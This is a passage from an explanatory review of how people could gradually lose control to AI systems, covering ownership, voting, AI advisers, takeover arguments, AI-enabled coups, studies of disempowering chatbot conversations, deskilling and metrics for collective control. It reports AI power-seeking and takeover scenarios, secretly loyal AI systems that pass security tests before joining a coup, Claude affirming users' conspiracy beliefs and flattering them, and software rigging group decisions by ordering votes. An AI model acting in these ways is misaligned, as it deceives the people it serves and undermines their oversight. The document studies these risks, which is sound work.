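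Recovery could be difficult even if nobody resisted it. In the story of the production web, people fail to agree on when to slow the automation down, or by how much. By the time they agree that the companies are harming them, they depend on those companies for their basic needs. Critch and Russell compare these people to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. In the best ending Critch and Russell offer, people work together to shut the companies down, then face decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

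## Could owners, voters or governments keep or regain control?

In the production web story, people regain control only by shutting down the companies that feed them. They might have had easier options earlier. Human shareholders presumably owned those companies, voters could have regulated them, and both groups could have asked their own AI systems for advice.

### Owning the machines

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that humanity would stay in charge if machines did all the work and their human owners lived on the proceeds. He compares these owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital, mainly land, and controlled politics. Aristocrats were well placed to make the huge investments that factories, canals and railways needed. Yet within one or two centuries they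 were a minor force at best, and in many countries they lost power peacefully.

Millidge points out that the new wealth took unfamiliar forms, so a family that kept its money in farmland missed most of the growth. Buying a share of everything would have been difficult, because much of the growth came from new firms that few outsiders could invest in. Many industrialists began with a small loan and then reinvested their profits, so they didn't need the landowners' money again. Landowners also struggled to set the right rent, because they knew roughly what a wheat field would yield and could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus, but had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn.

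Millidge argues that if owners capture less than 100% of growth, their share of the economy must shrink towards nothing. This is right, but the speed depends on how much of the growth they miss. Suppose people own everything in an economy worth 100, which then doubles ten times, and AI systems keep whatever their own capital earns. If people keep 99% of the growth on what they own, they have 199 out of 200 after the first doubling and still own about 95% of the economy after the tenth. If they keep half, they have 150 out of 200 after the first doubling and less than 6% of the economy after the tenth. Millidge thinks established owners probably capture less than half of new value today.

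Even in the second case, people end up about 58 times richer than they began. Their disempowerment is relative, which is what Millidge expects. He thinks people would probably live much better than they do now, just as many descendants of aristocrats live more comfortably than their powerful ancestors did.

The comparison has a weakness, because the aristocrats fell behind other people, who could own factories. A computer program generally can't own property, so the growth that today's owners miss goes to other humans, such as the founders of AI companies. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if AI systems had property of their own or some equivalent. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that support themselves independently of people, but he expects some to appear eventually, through mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy.

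His last reason applies even if AI systems own nothing. Shareholders already have limited control over their companies, because managers know far more about each one and have more reason to pay attention to it. If AI systems managed the companies, people might still own everything but have almost no control over how it was run. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar point to the podcaster Robert Wiblin about kings who once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

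Ownership also doesn't help people who own nothing. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that wealth will become more important after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. It warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste that has less reason to care about everybody else. Ownership could therefore keep some people rich for a very long time, but it is a weak guarantee that even they would control what their companies do.

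### What voters would have to notice

Votes are spread far more evenly than company shares. Millidge expects people's political power to outlast their economic power and to bring them part of the new wealth, because welfare states have been growing. A parliament can tax, regulate or take over AI companies without their consent, so voters could use the power they still have to make sure they keep it.

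To act in time, voters would have to notice that the government and employers need them less, which is harder to see than a fall in wages. Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from people's work, this share falls by five percentage points a year, and below 40% the government could withstand a general strike. Workers then have eight years before a strike stops being effective. If wages rise for the first six, as they might in the simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use, most voters have little to complain about until then. If they wait until wages stop rising to push for a law, and it takes three years to pass and come into effect, it arrives in the ninth year, too late. If they started in the fourth year, while their pay was still rising, the law would arrive with a year to spare.

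The figures are invented. A law passed late could still help, because people would still have their votes. But they could no longer back those votes with a strike, so they would depend more on officials being willing to carry out the law. Even voters who notice the problem in time may hesitate to act if they expect rival countries to automate anyway.

The objection that voters can legislate is stronger than the one about ownership, because laws can change who owns and controls the machines. But voters would have to act before most of them could feel any loss, accepting higher prices or slower growth because of a forecast that might be wrong.

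### Whose adviser?

AI systems could help people notice that they are losing control while they can still act. An AI adviser that read every budget and company report might warn a voter that her bargaining power was shrinking even as her wages rose. It could also negotiate with employers or write objections to planning applications for her. If engineers learned to align such advisers reliably, perhaps everyone could have one.

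But someone has to decide whom the adviser serves. The user may give it instructions, but the company that built it limits what it can say, and the government sets limits for the company. The company has little reason to make its product warn customers that they rely on it too much. An employer may also be able to afford a better adviser than its staff can. Even if both advisers serve their users faithfully, the employer could still win every negotiation.

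Even if AI advisers were perfectly loyal to their users, another problem would remain. Suppose each of a town's 100 shopkeepers asks her adviser whether to replace her staff with machines. Replacing them saves her 10 a year but costs the town's shops 15 in lost business, because the former staff have less to spend. The loss is spread evenly, so her own decision costs her only 0.15, and a loyal adviser tells her to go ahead. If all 100 follow this advice, each saves 10 and loses 15. The advisers could warn them that this will happen, but each shopkeeper would still do better by automating, whatever the others did.

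The shopkeepers need an agreement, and the advisers might be very useful here. They could find terms that everyone would accept and check whether anyone was cheating, work that often makes such agreements too expensive. Somebody would still have to enforce the terms and deal with competitors from the next town. Aligned advisers would therefore make collective action easier, but people would still need institutions to act through, and those institutions might already be losing their reasons to respond to what people want.

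### If AI gains power, must people lose it?

An AI system can gain power without anyone else losing any. Bales examines whether people would lose power in an AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize it. He separates power over people from power to do things, which money and technology provide. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But both parties can gain power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and her patients can do more than they could before.

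The argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with most goals is about power to do things, so it needs further premises to show that people will lose power. Bales looks for premises that would imply any of three kinds of loss.

| Kind of loss | What it means | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over people | They want human labour, or want to stop people interfering |
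| Incapacitation | People cannot build good lives | They work people too hard, repress them, or take resources people need |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity has no influence over how civilisation develops | They control people or most resources, and use this to shape civilisation |

One way to repair the argument is to suppose that AI systems would want power over people. This works only if the systems' abilities fall in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. A system that is too weak cannot control people, and one that is very strong may have no reason to, because it doesn't need their work and they can't threaten it. Systems might pass through this zone as they improve, but the zone may not exist if any system able to overpower people could also manage without them.

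This route also depends on force working better than trade. Even the winner of a war suffers losses, and people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. They might also ally themselves with some systems against others. Paying for human labour might therefore be safer for an AI system than forcing people to work. Payment can still give one side power over the other, as critics say China's loans for foreign infrastructure do, but the case for disempowerment would then be more complicated.

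The other repair does not depend on the zone or on force against people, because a system could take land or energy from people it neither needed nor feared. The scope of its goal would affect how much it took. A program asked for advice on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for most of the world's energy, but a program told to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, could always use more. In a mild version of this future, people keep the Earth and live well while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would still be disenfranchised, because it would have no say in most of what happened.

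Some people don't see that as a loss worth preventing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay argues that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad if AI agents deserve control over the future as much as human children do. Bales grants that AI systems with moral status might justly have more influence in a society that already included them, but says it doesn't follow that people should want this outcome while they are still deciding whether to create them.

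Bales ends with the ten claims that matter most to the case for radical disempowerment. Four concern goals: some AI systems will have them, some of these goals will be very broad, people will be unable to make sure the goals are good for humans, and seeking power will help achieve them. Three concern strength: some systems with goals will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, such systems will outnumber people, and people will willingly give them a great deal of power. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force beats cooperation, and that AI systems will gain power in ways that take it from others. Bales doesn't think all ten must be true, but he finds the case notably weaker if they don't hold.

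His analysis shows that a gain for AI does not necessarily mean a loss for humanity. It is a weaker objection to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which does not require any system to seek power over people. An AI system that needs nothing from people has less reason to dominate them, but institutions also have less reason to look after people they don't need, and trade protects people only while they have something to sell.

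### Would people stand for it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the gradual accounts given by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh make the public seem oddly passive. He says that in these accounts feedback only ever makes matters worse, hardly anybody resists effectively, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

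Jedlička describes several processes that could change the course of events:

- People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.
- Those beliefs can lead to organised conflict. People who lose their jobs may form a movement against AI, while people whose living depends on it defend it.
- Early choices can be hard to reverse. Britain's Parliament settled a dispute between incompatible railway gauges in 1846, and choices about how companies release and train AI models could have equally lasting effects.
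- Countries differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party has tighter control of companies and public debate.
- Some people become attached to AI companions, while others rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom.

He therefore expects many possible paths, some ending in disempowerment and others in regulation or revolt. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a breakthrough in AI, possibly before one happens. A prediction of disempowerment might therefore turn out to be wrong if enough people believed it and acted to stop it.

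The critique makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human control look less likely. If countries take different paths, a country that keeps people in charge could serve as an example to the rest, provided it could withstand competition from them. But the charge that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain only harmful feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, including how people learn to distrust new technology, but they think AI could outpace or suppress that resistance.

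The historical evidence for Jedlička's view is also mixed. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023. They went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use, but the studios still needed writers. These cases suggest that people will resist and that they have better prospects while others depend on their work. They don't show that resistance would succeed once that dependence ended.

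Jedlička does not specify when each process would prevail over the others, and leaves that to future research. Part of his criticism of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh therefore also applies to his own account. He also accepts that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before unrest broke out.

### A few people in command

People may also lose influence to other people. Wiener feared that a small group would use machines to control everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy, and sets out how.

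A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. A few insiders at a company or in government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion until nobody could stop the group.

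Today a coup needs a decisive coalition, a group whose support is enough for the coup to succeed, and that group usually includes many people with guns. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and others tried to seize power in Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is less than 1 in 20,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their choices aren't independent, but one refusal can encourage others. Replacing officers with obedient machines would remove these opportunities to refuse.

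A ruler who has won power must still keep his army and police loyal, but if he needs fewer helpers, he has fewer people to reward or fear.

In this outcome, unlike one in which machines take control, some human still decides what happens. Bales calls humanity "disenfranchised" only when no human process plays a central role, so the term would not apply even under a single dictator, though nearly everyone would still be disempowered. Alignment would make AI systems much less likely to seize power for themselves, but also ideal for helping people stage a coup.

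People might regain control somewhat more easily from a human dictator. He can change his mind, quarrel with his allies or die, although AI systems might keep enforcing his orders or protect a chosen successor. But he would have a personal interest in preventing people from regaining control, whereas a gradual loss of control could happen without anyone having such an interest.

Each of the two dangers could also make the other more likely. A government that has automated its army and civil service to save money has already removed many of the people who might refuse to support a coup. And a dictator who relies on AI systems he cannot understand may become a figurehead. Nobody is known to have carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on past coups and on reasoning about future systems.

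### How experts rank the risks

Experts appear to worry more about power passing to a few people than about a general loss of human agency. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. There were three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

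The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk they said they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carried on as usual, and once assuming that they took practical, affordable precautions. All the experts, whatever their field, also chose the three risks that concerned them most.

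Power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power and resources in a few hands, ranked in the top five for both severity and concern. On average, experts estimated an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, and 11% with precautions. Loss of human agency was outside the top five on both measures, and its estimated chance of causing such harm with precautions was between 5% and 10%. More experts claimed knowledge of loss of agency (127) than of power centralisation (80), so a lack of knowledgeable experts does not explain its lower ranking.

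The percentages are averages of personal judgements. A harm that cost more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic even if nobody lost any influence. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a proven record, and some had volunteered. People who study a risk may be unusually worried about it. Of the participants whose region was recorded, 79% came from North America or Europe.

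The ranking is particularly hard to apply to gradual disempowerment. Five years is a short time for a slow process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine sudden security disasters on their scale than gradual social change. Their definition of lost agency mainly covers people who delegate important decisions, feel disempowered or lose mental abilities, while other parts of the gradual thesis, such as unemployment, failures of governance and power centralisation, fall under separate headings. One participant who chose loss of agency as a top concern expected it to receive little attention, and thought that the next five years might offer the only real chance of avoiding the worst outcomes.

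## Are individual users already handing over their judgement?

Some people already let an AI system decide whom they should trust, whether they behaved badly and what to write to a partner. The experts surveyed about AI risks could only give opinions on this loss of agency. Chatbot conversations are more direct evidence because they show what people asked for and sometimes what they did with the answer.

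### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking the economy above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

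This differs from losing the ability to influence outcomes. The woman who sends the wrong comment could still have sent the right one. Conversely, a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his values counts as empowered in this sense, although he can't leave his cell.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the chance a conversation creates for one of these three distortions. They compare it to seeing a doctor. The doctor controls the patient's medicines and much of what he understands about his illness, but the patient is worse off only if the doctor acts against what he considers his best interest.

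A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for each distortion. For distortion of reality, a conversation was "moderate" if the assistant supported a questionable belief and "severe" if it confirmed a delusion. For distortion of actions, it was "severe" if the user had handed over many decisions in different parts of life. The model also rated four conditions that might make things worse: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the assistant and treating it as an authority. Finally, a model summarised groups of similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

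### What less than one in a thousand amounts to

The most common severe rating was for distorting reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe ratings each applied to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure. If 0.076% of those conversations carried a severe potential to distort reality, that would be about 76,000 a day. This estimate assumes that the chatbot behaves like Claude and attracts similar users. The number of people involved could be lower, because somebody in a crisis may come back several times a day.

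The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of use, but less than 1% of those conversations had this potential.

In some of the severe cases, Claude told users that technical glitches and chance events proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait first. It distorted users' view of reality more often by agreeing too eagerly than by inventing facts. Users typically asked for these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and seldom objected to them.

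The users came with their own aims and delegated the judgement to Claude, so Claude was not acting like the planner that misled an official to get his signature. But someone who relies on an assistant to tell her what is real has given up some of her ability to check how well it serves her.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and most went on believing it. In 0.018%, or about 270, they seemed to have acted against their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the assistant. But they could test this part of the method on only a handful of confirmed cases, so false alarms could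 also have inflated the figures.

The main ratings have a similar weakness. When a person rated 50 of the conversations, Opus's ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is good enough to sort conversations roughly, but not to measure something this rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for 50,000 of the 76,000 in the illustration, and a check of 50 conversations would probably miss the problem. In a separate test, the first filter erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one distortion.

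Anthropic was also studying its own product and used its own models to rate the conversations, which outsiders cannot inspect. It has a commercial interest in low figures, though the published findings are not flattering. The researchers released their prompts so that others could apply the same ratings to other assistants, whose rates may be very different.

### What users reward

To track change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. Rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what users discussed doesn't fully explain the increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rise continued gradually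 for months.

Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Alternatively, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain, making personal conversations a larger share of rated conversations. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude's users in general were handing over more of their judgement.

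For each of the three distortions, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users appeared to have acted against their values had a share well below average. This may be because people notice an action they regret but not a false belief.

Developers train models on ratings like these, which could teach the models to encourage dependence. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will favour and is used to guide training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model favoured. Selecting those did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the preference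 model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor prevented it.

Experiments can show what users would have thought or done without the assistant, which transcripts can't. Sharma and colleagues cite two that fit the patterns they found. Jakesch and co-authors (2023) had people write with the help of a language model that favoured one opinion, and what they wrote shifted towards it. Cheng and co-authors (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship. These results and the persuasion experiments make it more likely that some of the potential in the transcripts turns into real influence.

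### What people can do when the help is gone

Handing over a task may also weaken the skill it requires. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as disempowerment in itself, since a sailor with GPS may be no worse off for forgetting how to navigate by the stars. The loss matters if people need the skill to check the machine or to manage without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on how they work after losing AI help. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with a sidebar assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, that had been given the answers, while a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and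 skipped 11%. The analysis left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking GPT-5, which probably exaggerated the gap.

The second experiment fixed this by first testing everyone without AI. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers.

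| How people said they used the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers directly | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, without AI | – | 77% | 7% |

The people in the first three rows chose how to use the AI, so the table doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. All four groups had, however, done about equally well in the first test. Participants were also paid the same whatever they scored, so some may have lost interest when the answers stopped. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Still, the experiments show that even brief help can leave people doing worse on their own than if they had never had it. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by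 Bastani and co-authors (2025), in which practising maths with GPT-4 lowered high-school students' later unaided results, but less so when the system acted as a tutor.

Doctors have years of practice and much stronger reasons to try. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

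That is six fewer patients with a detected adenoma per hundred examinations. Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. It measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, only the improvement with AI was statistically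 significant. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss. It had no control group, the less experienced doctors had extra months of practice by the last phase, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two were about the same.

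Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors (2026) in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Ordinary practice might again explain some of the improvement. The evidence that AI helps beginners while they use it is stronger than the evidence that it permanently damages experts' skills.

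### Chess after the machines won

Machines have played chess better than professionals for decades. In *When machines take over*, the sociologist Anicker (2025) examined how this affected the game, drawing on forums, interviews and 271 hours of commentary from 11 major tournaments between 2013 and 2024.

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess programs, known as engines, could calculate far more positions than a person. But they judged those positions by rules that grandmasters had helped to write, and they were poor at long-term planning. Kasparov suspected that a human had secretly helped Deep Blue, which was plausible only because human help could still have improved its play. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without rules from grandmasters for judging positions. Anicker argues that since engines of this kind took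 over, people have had nothing to contribute to judging which move is objectively best.

Chess ratings give an idea of the gap. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and the engine Stockfish had an estimated 3642 in April 2025. In the usual rating formula, a player who is 760 points behind can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(760/400)) ≈ 0.012

points per game, or about one point in 80 games. Two draws and 78 defeats would do it. This is only a rough guide, because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

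Chess engines now set the standard for human play. A player's "accuracy" is how closely his moves match the engine's choices, and a "blunder" is a move that sharply lowers the engine's evaluation of his position. Commentators at the 2013 world championship worked without an engine, so viewers with a laptop often knew more than they did. Since 2014, broadcasts have usually shown the engine's evaluation as a bar, and commentators quickly take back an opinion when the bar moves against it. To praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they call it good "practically speaking".

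Players also prepare differently, memorising long sequences of opening moves from engines, often without fully understanding them. They may then go wrong soon after an opponent does something unexpected. Some choose slightly worse moves to avoid their opponent's preparation. But players have also learned new strategies from engines, and young ones can catch up faster because they no longer need years of traditional study. In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion at 18, the youngest ever.

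People are no longer the authority on what counts as good chess, but the profession has grown. Audiences and prize money are up, partly because the computer evaluation bar lets a beginner see at once that a grandmaster has made a terrible mistake. Power has also shifted between humans, as the website Chess.com now runs tournaments that rival those of the international federation and promotes faster games with more mistakes. Most people in chess are therefore better off in absolute terms but have less influence relative to the machines.

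Anicker warns against expecting the same elsewhere. Chess still needs human players, even though engines play better, because spectators want to see people struggle. They care about the result because the players do. But a patient waiting for a scan result mainly wants it to be right, and an employer has little reason to keep a human forecaster if a machine is more accurate. Anicker thinks people might keep a central place in art, sport, religion and friendship, but would find it harder to keep one in fields that others value mainly for their results.

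Government also differs from chess in that citizens disagree about what it should aim for, whereas a chess player wants to win and the engine is designed to do so. Anyone who doubts a chess engine can play against it, but there is no rating to show whether an AI adviser's budget is better than a minister's. Anicker expects people to keep their authority for longer where skill is hard to measure. But for the same reason, officials who defer to a machine may find it hard to tell whether they should.

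Chess players are also not allowed to consult an engine during a game, so every tournament tests what they can do alone. Few offices test this, and a firm might not discover how much its staff can still do without AI until the system breaks down.

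## How would anyone know that collective control was slipping?

Switching off an office's AI system for a day could show what its staff can still do without it, but not whether people still control what they decide together. A board of capable directors may have lost control of its decisions to the software that prepares its papers, and the minutes would not show it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, write that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking this kind of loss. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposes three metrics.

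### Counting the groups that can decide

The RAND model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, such as the group whose support a coup needs. In the usual definition, a coalition is decisive between two options, x and y, if the outcome is x whenever all its members prefer x, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

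Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have decision-making roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and join the groups that decide. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

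A five-person committee that decides by majority vote shows what the metrics can detect. Any three members can pass a motion but no two can, so every group of three is a minimal decisive coalition. There are (5 × 4 × 3) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 10 such groups. Suppose AI systems then replace the members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
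| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still have a majority, but only one of the ten coalitions is all human, so all three people have to agree to pass anything without an AI's vote. With three AI members, people can't pass anything by themselves, but the AI members can. The number of all-human coalitions falls most with the first replacement, when people still hold four of the five seats and probably feel quite safe.

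The minimal coalitions have three members in every row of the table, so only their composition shows the change. Disenfranchisement changes their size instead. If two people leave the original committee and nobody replaces them, the remaining three have three minimal coalitions of two people each. Every coalition is still all human, but two people can now do what used to take three.

Counting seats can also understate the power of AI members that vote alike. Suppose a committee has three people and two copies of the same model, which always vote together. The copies win unless all three people vote against them. If the pair votes yes or no at random, and each person does so independently, the copies are on the winning side seven times in eight and each person five times in eight. On a committee of five people voting independently at random, each would be on the winning side 11 times in 16.

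Few committees give an AI system a formal vote, but a member who always votes as her AI assistant advises has much the same effect, even though the minutes record a human vote. Anyone applying the composition metric to a real institution would therefore have to judge which of its people are making their own decisions, rather than rely on a membership list.

### Winning without a vote

Agenda control is even harder to see in the minutes. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three routes because people never learn about the options an AI system has left out. A system can also control the result without leaving out any options, by choosing the order of the votes.

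Suppose three councillors must choose what to build on an empty site: an arts centre (A), a bus station (B) or a clinic (C). One councillor ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A and the third C-A-B. In votes between two options, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. So the majority's preferences go round in a circle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The council's software schedules a vote between two of the options, then a vote between the winner and the remaining option.

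| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last always wins. The software can therefore get any of the three buildings chosen without casting a vote, even though every councillor votes freely at each stage.

The councillors could defend themselves by thinking ahead. If the first vote is between A and B, a councillor who sees that A would lose to C in the second vote may vote for B in the first, even though she prefers A. When all three reason like this, B wins instead of C. But software that predicts this can pick another order. If B meets C first, C wins, and if C meets A first, A wins. So even when the councillors think ahead, the software can get any of the three buildings chosen by setting the order of the votes.

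The councillors do better when one option would beat each of the others. If the third councillor ranked the options A-C-B, the arts centre would win whatever the order of the votes, as long as everyone voted for what they preferred. The software could then stop it only by keeping it off the list, in which case the bus station would beat the clinic.

The ten coalitions of the five-member committee would look the same whether or not an AI system had written the agenda, so an auditor would need to examine the options as well as the voters. The auditor could rerun the choice with the options in a different order, or restore some that the system had removed. In the earlier hiring example, the auditor could add a few candidates the program had rejected to the shortlist without identifying them. If the head of department often preferred them, the program had been making much of her decision for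 her.

The same mathematics offers a test that does not depend on who holds a seat. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome, and proposes judging it by the criteria theorists use for voting rules. One long-standing criterion is that if everybody prefers A to B, the outcome should not be B. A system that made every decision but always carried out the majority's wishes would leave the majority decisive. The test is whether the outcome changes when people want something else, which an auditor could check by changing the preferences fed into the system.

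### One coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state for the loss of agency, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". They offer it as a fixed reference point for monitoring how far a society has moved towards irreversible loss.

That description doesn't require the coalition to contain an AI system. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a mathematical study of how to combine conflicting beliefs into one, notes that when a decisive coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator. A human who settles every question alone is therefore a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Including human dictators may be a strength of the description, since nearly everyone would be disempowered under them too. But an observer would have to check who or what was in the coalition to know whether a human or an AI system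 was in charge.

A less sinister case also fits. Suppose the committee of five people changes its rules so that every decision needs all five votes. The whole committee is then the only minimal coalition, and it is decisive for every choice, yet each member has gained a veto. Conversely, if AI systems held all five seats under majority rule and voted independently, there would still be ten minimal coalitions. People would have lost all their votes without the committee reaching the end state. Interpreting the number of coalitions therefore requires knowing their size and membership, and the voting rule.

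The end state is also a poor guide to when a loss becomes hard to reverse, because that depends on the rules for changing the rules. If the committee can change its own membership by majority vote, people lose the power to remove the AI members at the third replacement, when they have only two votes left. If changing the membership takes four votes out of five, they lose it at the second, while they still have a majority for ordinary business. In either case, somebody outside the committee might be able to step in.

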